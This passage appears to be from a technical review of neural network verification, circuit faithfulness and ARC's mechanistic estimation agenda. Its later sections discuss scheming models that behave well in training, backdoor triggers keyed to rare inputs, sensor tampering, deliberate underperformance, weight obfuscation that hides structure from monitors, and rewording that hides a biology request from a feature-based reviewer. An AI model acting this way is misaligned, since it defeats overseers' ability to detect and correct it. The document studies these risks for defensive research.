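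A circuit can be right on every prompt in a sample and still fail on others, so a perfect score does not certify it. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, searched a model the size of GPT-2 for circuits that choose the right closing quotation mark (single or double) or the right closing bracket (square or curly). Somani tested the circuit from each search once on new prompts. The first bracket circuit was right on all the prompts used to find it, but on only 247 of 256 new ones. The second, found with twice as many prompts, got 255 of 256 right. The third, found with 768 prompts, got all 512 new ones right, but only by keeping 340 connections and all 144 of the model's attention heads, so it simplified the model very little. By the rule of three, that perfect score still allows an error rate of up to about 0.6%. The quote circuit from the same search had 17 connections and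 got one of 512 new prompts wrong.

### Different circuits that pass the same test

A network can contain many circuits that each reproduce its behaviour perfectly, though people usually assume that a behaviour has one correct explanation, which a good enough test would pick out. Méloux and colleagues checked this assumption with networks small enough to try every possibility. One network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, a function of two binary inputs that gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The researchers ran every possible circuit in it as if it were a separate network, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly.

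The researchers then asked what each neuron in those circuits could be doing. For example, a neuron might act as an AND gate if its activation is high only when both of its inputs count as 1. Each perfect circuit allowed an average of about 536 consistent interpretations of this kind, for a total of more than 45,000. Starting from an algorithm instead did not produce a single explanation either. The researchers took two candidate algorithms for XOR and searched for places in the network where the activations behaved like the algorithm's intermediate steps, even when they changed those steps by hand. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 different ways altogether.

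As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but the effect levelled off after four functions. In a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models may behave differently, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

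If a verifier proves that a circuit matches the network on every input in a set, and that the circuit has the desired property on that set, then the network has the property there too. This holds even if many other circuits match the network equally well. The ambiguity matters when someone uses the circuit to predict what the network will do outside the set, because two circuits that agree on every tested input may disagree on others. It also matters when someone interprets an intermediate step, because another equally good explanation may give that step a different meaning.

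### Bounding outputs over a continuous set

Sampling can't test every input in a continuous set, such as all the images one can make by changing each pixel of a photograph by up to 1%. A neural network verifier is a program that takes a network, a set of inputs like this one and a description of unacceptable outputs, and tries to prove by calculation that no input in the set produces an unacceptable output.

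One common method passes the whole set of inputs through the network layer by layer. Suppose two identical neurons receive the same number x, between −1 and 1, and each replaces negative numbers with zero. Each output then lies between 0 and 1. If the network subtracts one output from the other, the result is always 0, but a program that takes each output's worst case separately, as in the Max-of-K example, gives a range of −1 to 1.

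A better method keeps track of where the uncertainty comes from. It writes every activation as

centre + β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + …,

where the g's are fixed numbers and each β is an unknown between −1 and 1 that different activations can share. Additions and multiplications by fixed weights preserve this form exactly. The step that replaces negative numbers with zero does not, so the program encloses it between two parallel lines. For x between −1 and 1, the output always lies between 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.5, and the program writes it as 0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25β, with a new β for each neuron. When the network subtracts the two outputs, the 0.5x terms cancel and the answer lies between −0.5 and 0.5. That is still too wide, but half as wide as before. Splitting the set at x = 0 would give exactly 0, because each neuron follows a straight line on either side, though the number of pieces can double with every neuron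 the program splits.

The program therefore returns a proof, a counterexample, or no decision because the enclosure was too loose. If the calculation is sound, the program never reports a proof of a false claim. To check a circuit, researchers feed the circuit and the full network the same input and treat them as one larger network whose output is the difference between their outputs. The program then tries to prove that this difference never exceeds δ.

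### Proved circuits in vision networks

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* uses this construction to search for circuits as well as to check them. The search starts with the whole network and goes through the components one at a time, removing each only if the verifier can prove that what remains still matches the network. The researchers compared this with an otherwise identical search that tests each removal on sampled inputs. They found 100 circuits with each method on each of four standard image datasets, and measured what share stayed within the tolerance for every small change to the images.

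| Images | Sampled circuits that held | Proved circuits that held | Average size, sampled / proved | Average time, sampled / proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 100% | 16.5 / 19.2 | 0.2 s / 50 min |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 100% | 12.6 / 15.8 | 0.3 s / 10 min |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 100% | 28.9 / 29.6 | 0.1 s / 17 min |
| Runway views (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 100% | 5.8 / 6.8 | 0.01 s / 3 min |

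Most of the sampled circuits failed. The proved circuits needed only a few more components (neurons for the digits, image filters for the rest) but took thousands of times longer to compute.

This first guarantee, input robustness, fixes the values outside the circuit (at zero in this experiment) and varies the input. A second guarantee, patching robustness, fixes the input and requires the circuit to match the network for any values of the other components that some input in a stated region could produce. This partly addresses the problem that Miller and colleagues raised, because the result no longer depends on one arbitrary replacement value. Of the circuits that researchers found by setting the other components to zero or to their averages, between 33% and 63% passed, depending on the images and the method.

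The third guarantee is that the circuit is small. Removing components one at a time can leave a circuit larger than necessary, because errors sometimes cancel. Suppose a network's six components compute b, a, a, a XOR b, a XOR b and 0, and the network combines them all with XOR. The duplicates cancel, so the output is b. The first three components form a correct circuit, and removing any one of them makes it incorrect. But removing both copies of a leaves a single component that still computes b.

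The researchers prove that this cannot happen if a circuit satisfies both robustness guarantees, the patching region contains the input region, and values from different inputs in the patching region can be combined. Under those conditions, adding a component to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, because the second guarantee covers any value the component might take. The one-at-a-time search then ends with a circuit that would become unfaithful if any group of components were removed. A smaller circuit might still exist elsewhere in the network. To limit how much smaller it could be, the researchers look for groups of components where every faithful circuit must include at least one component from each group. The fewest components that satisfy this requirement give a lower bound on circuit size, and in some runs the search found a circuit of that size.

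These guarantees hold only near the chosen images. A circuit that provably matches the network on slightly altered copies of one traffic sign photo may not match it on a photo of a different sign. The networks studied are also small.

### Circuits that stay the same when the examples change

Researchers find a circuit using a set of examples of the behaviour, and swapping a few examples for equivalent ones can produce quite a different circuit. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a guarantee against this. The method deletes each example with probability p, runs an ordinary circuit search on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times with new deletions. It keeps a component only if it appears in more than a fraction τ of the searches.

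One can see why this gives a guarantee by imagining that somebody changes r of the examples. With probability p^r, a random deletion removes all r of them, and then the search sees the same data as before. The change can therefore lower a component's share of the searches by at most 1 − p^r. A component that started above τ keeps its majority as long as τ − (1 − p^r) is at least one half, which gives

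r ≤ log(1.5 − τ) / log p.

For images, the researchers mostly used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which protects against one changed example. For language tasks with more examples, the guarantee covered as many as 59 changes. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty because the method estimates each share from a finite number of searches.

The method treats the search as a black box and needs no neural network verifier, so it works on much larger networks than the proofs above. Reusing computation keeps the total time to about 2.4 times that of a single search. In an image classifier with 101 layers, the stable circuits kept about 34% of the components and recognised their own class 95% of the time, compared with 83% for the best ordinary circuits, which kept 70% of the components. The neurons the method dropped often responded to things that merely accompany the object, such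 as the wrist under a digital watch.

But the guarantee covers only which components belong to the circuit. A stable circuit could produce harmful behaviour, and it need not match the network. On one set of difficult photographs, the full network was right 7% of the time and the stable circuits 94%, so they disagreed on most of the images. For a verifier who wants to know what the network will do, this disagreement is a failure of faithfulness. Anani and colleagues present the result as evidence that the circuits capture the concept better, which may also be true.

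### Quotes and brackets in language models

Language models are harder to check than image classifiers, partly because of attention. An attention head multiplies numbers derived from one token by numbers derived from another. A solver has to treat both as unknown, and products of unknowns are much harder to solve for than sums. Somani began with a model built from parts that a solver can handle more easily. It has about 8,000 weights and a vocabulary of 32 tokens, and each of its two tasks, closing quotes and closing brackets, has only 128 possible inputs.

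Somani proved four properties of each circuit. It chooses the right closing symbol on every input, it ignores differences that should not matter, it uses each of its connections on at least one input, and its choice survives small changes to its final activations. The quote circuit has three connections and the bracket circuit six. Running all 128 inputs would settle the first property, but not the last, which covers a continuous range of changes. The model scores each symbol by multiplying the final activations by a list of weights u and adding up. If every activation can shift by at most ε, the right symbol's lead over a wrong one can fall by at most

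ε × (sum of |u_right − u_wrong| over all activations).

The choice is safe whenever the lead is larger than this.

A solver can also refute a description. In a separate experiment, Somani proposed a short rule for how a circuit tracks quotation marks that matched every example in the data. But the solver found a three-symbol input for which the circuit selected a single quote and the rule predicted a double quote.

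The direct approach failed on a model the size of GPT-2, which uses 768 numbers for each token, because the formulas for circuits taken from the trained network were intractable. Somani then changed the network to make the formulas easier to solve. One change removed a step that rescales the activations, which made the network slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Somani also replaced two attention heads with short fixed rules about which earlier token to copy from, and retrained only the weights that carry information through those heads. The final quote circuit has three connections and uses just one of the rules. A program verified all four properties on 1,280 prompts in 67 seconds. There is no equivalent result for brackets at this size.

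The proof applies only to the altered model and the 1,280 listed prompts, and the solver found an input outside the list on which the circuit fails. Other parts of the model can also do the circuit's job. Before installing the rules, Somani switched off both original heads, and the model still chose the right quotation mark on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts. A proof that a circuit gives the right answers does not show that the model depends on it, so disabling a dangerous circuit on the basis of such a proof might not remove the behaviour.

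### Replacement networks and small changes of wording

In larger language models, researchers often trace circuits through a replacement network. A sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the activations at one point in the model from a few active features. A transcoder is trained to reproduce the output of one of the model's layers of neurons. In both cases researchers interpret the features of the replacement, so the accuracy of their interpretation is limited by how closely the replacement matches the model.

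Ladner and Althoff define a match over a continuous set of activations. A sparse autoencoder is δ-equivalent to the model on the set if, for every activation vector H in it,

|H_i − SAE(H)_i| ≤ δ for every coordinate i,

where SAE(H) is the reconstruction. For a transcoder, the condition compares its output with that of the layer it imitates. To build the set, the researchers take a sentence, vary its wording before a chosen word, record the model's activations at that word, and draw the smallest box that contains them all. The box also contains points that no real sentence would produce.

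In five families of open models, they first searched these boxes for points that changed the list of the 20 most active features as much as possible. They measured overlap as the number of features in both top-20 lists divided by the number in either. When the box came from replacing a single word with a synonym, the overlap in the worst layer ranged from 0.70 for GPT-2's transcoder to 0.27 for its sparse autoencoder, where only eight or nine of the 20 features stayed in the top 20. With whole-sentence paraphrases, the overlap fell as low as 0.05, or about two features.

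One example is a question about how someone could culture a sample with laboratory equipment. Four of the eight most active features at the word "culture" concern biology. The researchers searched the box for single-synonym changes and found a point where all four had dropped out of the top eight. A safety reviewer who relied on the top eight features would then see nothing biological in the request. Because the researchers searched for this point deliberately, the result does not show that an ordinary change of wording would have the same effect.

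Stable features are not enough, because a replacement network that always showed the same harmless features would have perfect overlap. Ladner and Althoff therefore also used a verifier to bound the error δ. In GPT-2's first layer, they proved a bound below 1 for the sparse autoencoder, which is about as large as the changes that rewording causes in the model's own activations. The bounds were larger in later layers. A direct search for bad inputs also found larger errors there, so looseness in the verifier's bounds does not explain the whole increase.

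Retraining the sparse autoencoder for GPT-2's sixth layer with a penalty on the size of the whole set of possible errors cut the proven bound by roughly 90%. The retrained autoencoder also used fewer features, about 14 at a time instead of 74, and reconstructed unaltered sentences slightly less well. The median bound was still about 50, in a layer where the typical box extends only about 0.7 in each direction. The verifier could prove for only two or three of the 20 most active features that they stay in the top 20 throughout the box.

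That low number is partly due to GPT-2 itself, which changes its prediction of the next word for 21% of the single-synonym paraphrases. When the model's computation changes, a faithful replacement network should show different features. Two or three is also only the number of features that the verifier could prove survive, so the true number may be higher.

Ladner and Althoff verified each layer separately, starting from a box around recorded activations. To certify a whole model, they would have to show that every possible output of one layer falls inside the box they verified for the next. At GPT-2's sixth layer, the boxes are about five times too small. Larger boxes would make the bounds looser, so the researchers suggest retraining parts of the model to make its outputs vary less. Even with a proof covering every layer, people reading a replacement network's features would miss an unsafe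 behaviour if the network had never learned a feature for it.

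## Estimating behaviour from the weights without running the network

Suppose a monitoring program labels an AI system's output catastrophic only when three conditions all hold, and each condition holds on one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophic output is 10^-18, so a tester would need about 10^18 random runs to expect a single case. A tester who knows about the three conditions can estimate each condition's probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results. The example comes from *Competing with sampling* (2025) by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group that tries to deduce what a network will do from its weights.

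Three million runs, a million for each condition, give only a rough estimate, because each condition will turn up about once. Measuring each rate to within 10% takes about a hundred times as many runs, still far fewer than 10^18. The assumption that the conditions are independent matters far more than this sampling error. If the three conditions always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. The estimate therefore requires knowledge of how the parts of the network depend on each other, and the verifier has to decide what to assume about the parts that nobody has explained.

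### Best guesses in place of worst cases

A proof has to allow for the worst case in whatever parts of the network remain unexplained. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) supported the work of Gross and colleagues on compact proofs, but it does not expect provable guarantees to work for large networks. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) gives two reasons. Error terms build up, which is what loosened the Max-of-K bounds, and it is very hard to prove that something has no structure. For example, people are confident without a proof that one in ten of the digits of π is a zero, because they know of no pattern that would make it otherwise.

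ARC wants to reason about networks in the same way. Its "heuristic explanations" treat the parts of a network as unrelated unless someone has found a relation between them, and give a best guess on that basis. The guess can change when someone finds more structure. Researchers who study circuits already do this informally. When they find that a curve-detecting neuron feeds a later neuron, they conclude that the later neuron responds to curves too, without proving that no third neuron cancels the signal.

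ARC tried the approach on the Max-of-K network by estimating the error terms that the proofs had to bound. This gave accuracy estimates much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proven lower bounds were. Unlike a proven lower bound, however, an estimate can be higher than the true accuracy.

### The matching sampling principle

An estimate that might be wrong needs some standard of quality, and ARC uses random sampling as the standard. Its matching sampling principle is a conjecture that for every kind of network, some deductive method is at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. The statement uses four symbols:

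- M_θ is the network, with architecture M and weights θ. It takes a context c and an input x and returns a number, which could be 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 for any other.
- π is an explanation of the network's structure, at most about as long as the list of weights.
- G is the estimator, an algorithm that reads θ, π and c and estimates the average of M_θ(c, x) over random inputs x.
- ε is the tolerance. A smaller ε demands more accuracy and allows more time.

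According to the principle, every architecture has an estimator G, and every set of weights has an explanation π, such that two conditions hold for every ε:

running time of G ≤ constant × (time to run M_θ once) / ε²

average over c of (G's estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × average over c of (variance of M_θ(c, x) over x)

Sampling with 1/ε² runs meets both conditions, so ε = 0.01 corresponds to 10,000 runs. If G had to estimate only one number, π could contain that number. Choosing the context c at random prevents this, because G then has to be able to estimate many different numbers for the same network, and π is too short to list them all.

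The third condition is that G must be "mechanistic". ARC has no formal definition of the word, but loosely it means that the estimator must deduce its answer from the network's structure. Suppose a simple analysis of a network with n-bit inputs predicts an average output of 0, but a hundred trial runs all return 1. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator would include those hundred outputs but not extrapolate from them to other inputs, so its estimate would be 100/2^n, which is practically zero. If the network always returns 1, ARC expects there to be a short explanation, but the estimator cannot give 1 until someone supplies that explanation.

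The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by the researcher Mike Winer, extends this rule to every component of a network and to anything a program might build from the components. A mechanistic estimator may choose at random which inputs to examine, but it may never treat them as representative of the others. The rule exists because a deceptive network could behave well on every input anyone tries. Sampling satisfies the other two conditions, so the principle would be trivial without the third, and most of the conjecture's content therefore depends on the undefined word.

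ARC argues for the principle with an example. A circuit takes 100 input bits and returns 0 or 1. A simple analysis predicts an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49, and the difference is too large to be chance. About 10,000 random runs would be enough to detect it. The difference may arise because several parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs, in which case π can describe the resulting correlations. Or the output may depend only on the first ten bits, with the circuit happening to return 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. In that case, π only has to identify the ten bits, and the estimator can run all 1,024 cases.

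If there is time for only 512 of those cases, the estimator does only slightly better than sampling. This is why the principle guarantees only that the estimator will match sampling, which is a weak guarantee for rare failures. If a failure has probability p, the variance of the output is about p, so the principle allows an error of about ε√p. To bring this error below p, 1/ε² has to be at least 1/p. For a failure rate of one in a billion, the principle therefore guarantees this accuracy only with as much computation as a billion runs. Any reduction in computation has to come from structure in the particular network. ARC expects trained networks to have a great deal of structure, and so expects to beat sampling on them by a wide margin.

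### Measuring an explanation in bits

The "no coincidence principle" rests on the belief that a striking pattern always has a reason. Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, credits the mathematician Timothy Gowers with the name and says that most mathematicians and physicists hold some form of the principle. When an experiment with billiard balls or prime numbers gives a surprising result, people have nearly always eventually found an explanation.

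The computational no-coincidence conjecture is a formal version for random reversible circuits, which turn each string of 3n bits into a different string of the same length. Of the inputs that end in n zeros, about 2^n should produce outputs that also end in n zeros. A circuit with no such inputs would be an extraordinary coincidence. The conjecture is that every circuit with no such inputs has a fairly short explanation that a fast program can check, and that for 99% of random circuits no explanation would pass the check.

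ARC also proposes a way to score explanations, which it calls surprise accounting:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

Both terms are in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a coin toss. ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, which returns TRUE on all 256 combinations. With no explanation, this is as surprising as 256 correct calls in a row, or 256 bits. A partial explanation is that the last gate is an OR, which returns TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs. This explanation adds 1 bit but reduces the remaining surprise to 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106 bits.

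The bottom half of the circuit is the exact negation of the top half. Describing this pattern takes 15 bits for the NOT gates and 7 for the ANDs and ORs, bringing the total to 23 with the first bit. That leaves nothing to explain, because "A or not A" is always true. The circuit's designer built one half at random and negated it to make the other, so there was no more structure to find.

This explanation is a proof, but the score works equally well for explanations that are not. For memorised facts, a lookup table is good enough if no other explanation of the network's answers has a lower score. Since the score is a number, a program could search for explanations that reduce it, much as training searches for weights that reduce errors.

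### Passing a summary through the layers

ARC's most developed method works on multilayer perceptrons, networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of such a network when its inputs follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. The weights are random but known, and the method uses them to predict the average for that particular network.

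Cumulant propagation is a method that carries a statistical summary of all possible inputs through the network. The summary consists of numbers called cumulants. First-order cumulants are the averages of the activations, and second-order cumulants are their variances and covariances. A covariance measures how much two activations rise and fall together. Cumulants of third order and above are zero for a Gaussian distribution, so they measure how far the distribution of the activations is from Gaussian.

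Each layer first multiplies activations by weights and adds them up, and the program can calculate exactly how this changes each cumulant. Each unit then applies a nonlinearity, usually the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The program has to approximate the effect of this second step. It starts by treating the sum that enters the unit as Gaussian, and calculates the mean and variance of the output.

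Take one unit that adds two independent inputs, x₁ and x₂, with weights 0.6 and 0.8. Each input has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The sum then has an average of 0 and a variance of 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. For a Gaussian sum with average μ and standard deviation σ, the average after the ReLU is

μ × Φ(μ/σ) + σ × φ(μ/σ),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of it. Here μ is 0 and σ is 1, so the average output is φ(0), or 0.399. The average of the squared output is 0.5, because the ReLU keeps half of the distribution. The variance is therefore 0.5 − 0.399², or 0.341. These figures describe every possible input, and the program has not run any.

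To continue, add a second unit that applies a ReLU to x₁ alone, and a third that receives the first unit's output minus half of the second's. The third unit's sum has an average of 0.399 − 0.5 × 0.399 = 0.199. To find its variance, the program needs the covariance of the two outputs. The covariance before the ReLUs was 0.6. A ReLU has slope 1 for half of its inputs and slope 0 for the other half, so as a first approximation each ReLU halves the covariance, leaving 0.15. The variance of the third unit's sum is then

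0.341 + 0.25 × 0.341 − 0.15 = 0.276.

Putting these numbers into the formula gives an average output of 0.324 for the third unit, about a quarter higher than the true value of 0.261. Most of the error comes from treating the third unit's sum as Gaussian, even though it is exactly zero whenever both earlier units are off, which happens about 35% of the time.

The method is least accurate on tiny networks. In a layer with hundreds of units, each sum combines hundreds of small contributions, so by the central limit theorem it is close to Gaussian. Units in wider layers are also less correlated, typically by about 1/16 for two units in the same layer at width 256, so approximating their covariance adds little error. The program corrects much of the remaining error by also tracking third-order or fourth-order cumulants.

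Halving at each ReLU gives the wrong value for a unit's variance, which is its covariance with itself. For the first unit above, it would give 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 instead of 0.341, and making the network wider would not reduce this error. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate such terms separately. When the highest order of cumulant they track in full is odd, they also track a sum of certain cumulants of the next order. When they removed both corrections, the error no longer fell as the network grew wider, and the method did worse than sampling.

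### Random networks

Let n be the width of the network and K the highest order of cumulant that the program tracks. Wu and colleagues prove that the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/n^K. To reach a squared error of about ε², sampling needs about 1/ε² runs of about n² operations each, or n²/ε² operations in total. The fastest version of cumulant propagation needs about n/ε² operations, so it is n times faster, ignoring constant factors. The proof covers networks of fixed depth with polynomial nonlinearities, and it assumes that ε² shrinks at least as fast as 1/n². The error bound is an average over random weights, so it does not limit the error for any one network.

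A ReLU is not a polynomial, so the researchers tested ReLU networks by experiment. They measured the true averages with about 17 billion random runs. At width 256 with four hidden layers, the method beat sampling across amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude, and in some cases it reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the operations. With two hidden layers, it needed about a thousandth of the operations. Two other common nonlinearities gave similar results. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads its samples more evenly, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only one to ten.

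The advantage shrinks in deeper networks. With eight hidden layers at the same width, the method began to do worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the method's squared error grows as (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers, and their measurements roughly agree. Sampling error, by contrast, does not depend on depth. In narrow networks, tracking more cumulants can make the estimate worse.

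The method as it stands also compares less well with sampling on running time than on operation count. It was still faster than sampling in networks with two hidden layers, but often slower in deeper ones. The researchers attribute most of this discrepancy to a small share of the operations, which they wrote in unoptimised code, and they expect more engineering to fix it.

The results on rare events matter most to a verifier. Wu and colleagues replaced the last nonlinearity with a threshold, so that the average output became the probability that a unit's sum exceeds 3. They compared cumulant propagation with 5,695 random runs, which need a similar number of operations. If none of those runs failed, they would support an upper bound on the failure probability of only about one in 1,900. Cumulant propagation estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a typical error below 30%.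 It outperformed the alternatives down to probabilities of roughly two in a hundred million, below which no method did much better than guessing zero.

These estimates go far beyond what sampling could achieve with the same compute, though they don't reach one in a billion. The 30% is also a typical error across a group of random networks, so the error for any one network could be larger.

### From random weights to trained ones

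Although nobody needs a certificate for a network with random weights, the Alignment Research Center studies such networks because every network starts out random. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) compares the plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, and the inductive step would be a way to update the estimator after each small change that training makes to the weights.

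Training breaks the assumption that higher-order cumulants are small. A trained network might respond to a particular combination of ten features but to none of them separately, and a summary that stops at the fourth order could miss this. ARC suspects that the estimator will need extra advice about which higher-order cumulants to track. One idea is for the advice to describe a more structured random process that would typically produce weights like the trained ones. ARC sees a problem with the simplest form of this idea, because a network could begin by scrambling its own weights in a way that hides the important structure.

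ARC's closest theoretical work on trained networks covers networks with a single, very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the second layer of weights. In 2025 ARC reported substantial progress on this case but no full solution. Cumulant propagation does not work there, because the largest cumulants may not be the low-order ones. ARC has also matched sampling on several problems outside neural networks, such as estimating how often a random logical formula is true. Trained networks poorly fit the conditions under which these methods have worked, which *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) describes as functions and distributions with "sufficient symmetry, rather than being highly complex".

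Experiments on trained language models have been less encouraging. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes tests on transformers with one to four layers and about a million weights. Each method had to estimate how often the model's top choice for the next token would be a particular rare token. The true probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and each method could use about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model.

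The best method based on internals split each run's final activations into two parts and, assuming the parts were independent, recombined them across runs. This gave it many more artificial examples than it had runs, and it beat plain sampling. Importance sampling did better still. It draws inputs that make the rare token more likely, then corrects the count for that bias. It uses gradients to choose the inputs but otherwise treats the model as a black box. This was a limited test of internal methods, since the best of them used only the model's last hidden layer and still relied on samples.

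In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened a public contest to improve its estimates for random networks with eight hidden layers and a width of 256, where its methods struggle. Contestants may use any method, including sampling. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) says that good estimates for trained networks are hard to produce "even for tiny models". Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, confirmed that summer that ARC had not yet made the step from random to trained networks. Christiano wrote that ARC could not yet fully explain even the simplest networks, and that explaining AlgZoo, a collection of very small trained models, would be a huge milestone.

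If the step succeeds, developers could use the estimates in training as well as in checking. Cumulant propagation produces estimates that a training program can differentiate, so the program can adjust the weights to lower the estimated rate of a dangerous event even if the event never occurs during training. Ordinary training provides no information about such an event. Wu and colleagues tried training on estimates on a small scale, using them to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16. It worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. Training to lower an estimate will also favour weights for which the estimate is wrongly low, which is why Winer says the estimator has to be robust to adversarial pressure.

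### What a verifier would be accepting

ARC does not expect people to be able to check an estimate by reading the explanation behind it, because the explanation π could be as large as the network and just as hard to read. Christiano gives the example of a chess program that plays badly on purpose in some positions. The explanation would never state that the program is not trying. But an estimator using the explanation would report a lower chance of winning in those positions, because whatever makes the program try is part of what makes it win.

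The estimator may also be unable to check whether π is true. A wrong explanation can make an estimate wrong, though it cannot make a compact proof certify something false. If π describes three conditions as independent when they always occur together, the estimator will report a probability of 10^-18 for an event that happens once in a million runs.

ARC considered requiring that the estimator be able to verify π, but prefers the principle without this requirement. Verification would multiply the permitted running time by the size of the network, or about a billion for a network with a billion weights. Some true explanations may also be impossible to verify from the weights. Suppose a developer trains a huge number of networks from different random seeds and keeps the one that fails most often. Its failure rate is a result of the selection, and there may be no structure in the weights that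 explains it. A program with access to the selection results could report that the network fails unusually often, but could not give a short proof of this.

ARC therefore wants the explanation to come from the training run. In the version of the principle that it calls "train and explain", a second program observes the training and builds π in about the time the training takes. The error condition must then hold on average over the random choices made in training. Building π this way would roughly double the cost of developing a model, which ARC considers a small expense for avoiding a catastrophe.

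Cryptography gives another reason to monitor training. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody with realistic computing power can learn more from its code than from running it. Winer writes that if someone scrambled a network's weights this way, analysing the finished weights would be hopeless. A program that monitored training could record the network's structure as it formed, before it was hidden.

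When an explanation is built during training, the verifier can check only the procedure that produced the estimate. It could confirm that the explaining program observed the real training run, that nobody altered the program's output, and that the estimator has been accurate on other networks where sampling can confirm the answer. Accepting the estimate would then be like accepting a reading from a calibrated instrument. A theorem bounding the estimator's average squared error over training runs would give stronger assurance. If that average were at most E, at most 1% of runs could have a squared error above 100 × E. No such theorem exists for trained networks of practical interest.

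Even with the theorem, the verifier would need to have access to the training run or trust whoever supervised it. A regulator that has only the finished weights and does not trust the developer could check a compact proof but could not rely on a mechanistic estimate.

### Objections to the wider plan

The most detailed criticism comes from David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher. Hilton (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, recommended Matolcsi's three posts to anyone wanting to understand the objections to ARC's plans. The posts cover finding explanations, detecting anomalies and estimating low probabilities. Matolcsi thinks the full plan has almost no chance of succeeding.

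Finding explanations is difficult partly because much of what a language model learns, such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack", has no deeper reason behind it. A program that looks for explanations must accept such facts as given, or it will waste effort on them. But it must not accept "the model behaves well in training" as given, because a verifier needs to know why the model behaves well. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025) describes the difficulty in terms of a limited capacity for explanation. The program has to devote enough of this capacity to scheming (behaving well in training in order to pursue other aims later), even though scheming makes no difference to the model's training performance, while not devoting capacity to all the other things that make no difference.

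ARC also hopes to use explanations to detect anomalies. A program that has an explanation of why a model's outputs usually look good might detect when one looks good for a different reason, for example because the model has tampered with a sensor. Matolcsi objects that an honest model also reasons in unusual ways in new situations. A scheming model could have the same reason for everything it does, during and after training, so the program would detect nothing unusual. Winer reports that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that ARC has mostly set it aside for now.

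Matolcsi's objection about low probabilities bears most directly on certification. A model could behave well except when its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. This trigger, like a secret string of twelve letters, is so rare in random inputs that the model would pass even if its probability of misbehaving on them were estimated perfectly.

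Hilton's partial answer is that testers only need a distribution in which the trigger occurs with a probability the estimator can detect, not the exact input that triggers the misbehaviour. If a model misbehaves only when given evidence that the year is 2032, testers can randomise the names and events in fake newspaper articles, so that a few combinations might trigger the misbehaviour. They could even define a distribution by a property they cannot produce themselves, such as "inputs that contain the factors of this number", and a good enough estimator might handle it. In either case, someone must first think of roughly the right kind of trigger.

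People's requests to an AI system follow no known formula, so an estimator has to learn about them from samples. This seems to break the rule against trusting samples. Winer argues that the rule exists because training may have shaped the model to fool its overseers, whereas nothing has shaped the outside world to do so. On this view, developers can sample inputs freely as long as they analyse the model mechanistically.

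The argument is weaker than it would have been a few years ago. Users now paste in text that other models wrote, and agents spend much of their time reading the output of other agents, so some inputs come from heavily optimised systems. Sampling can still measure how common such inputs are today, but the inputs may change quickly when somebody releases a new model, and an attacker can choose them.

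Responding to these criticisms, ARC's Hilton agreed that explaining everything a network does is a daunting aim, and said that ARC was concentrating in the short term on the more limited goal of heuristic explanations for neural networks. In 2026, a member who had recently rejoined ARC returned to Matolcsi's first post and wrote that the group now had "much clearer answers to most of these questions", describing those answers as bolder, though perhaps no more comforting.

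Christiano says the plan depends on two claims. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, so that a search comparable to training could explain what training produces. He gives this less than an even chance. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time, and thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

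## What it costs to find a mechanism

Christiano's second claim, that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, is about how much work is needed. Someone has to find the mechanism, a verifier then has to check the description once, and some or all of this work has to be repeated whenever the developer changes the weights. The proof lengths that Gross and colleagues measured cover only the checking.

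### When inspection is cheaper than testing

Let F be the cost of finding the mechanism, t the cost of testing one case by running the network, and c the cost of checking one case internally. If a single check covers many inputs at once, c is the cost of that check divided by the number of tests it replaces. For N cases, testing costs t × N and inspection costs F + c × N, so inspection is cheaper when

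N > F / (t − c).

If c is as large as t, inspection never becomes cheaper, however many cases there are.

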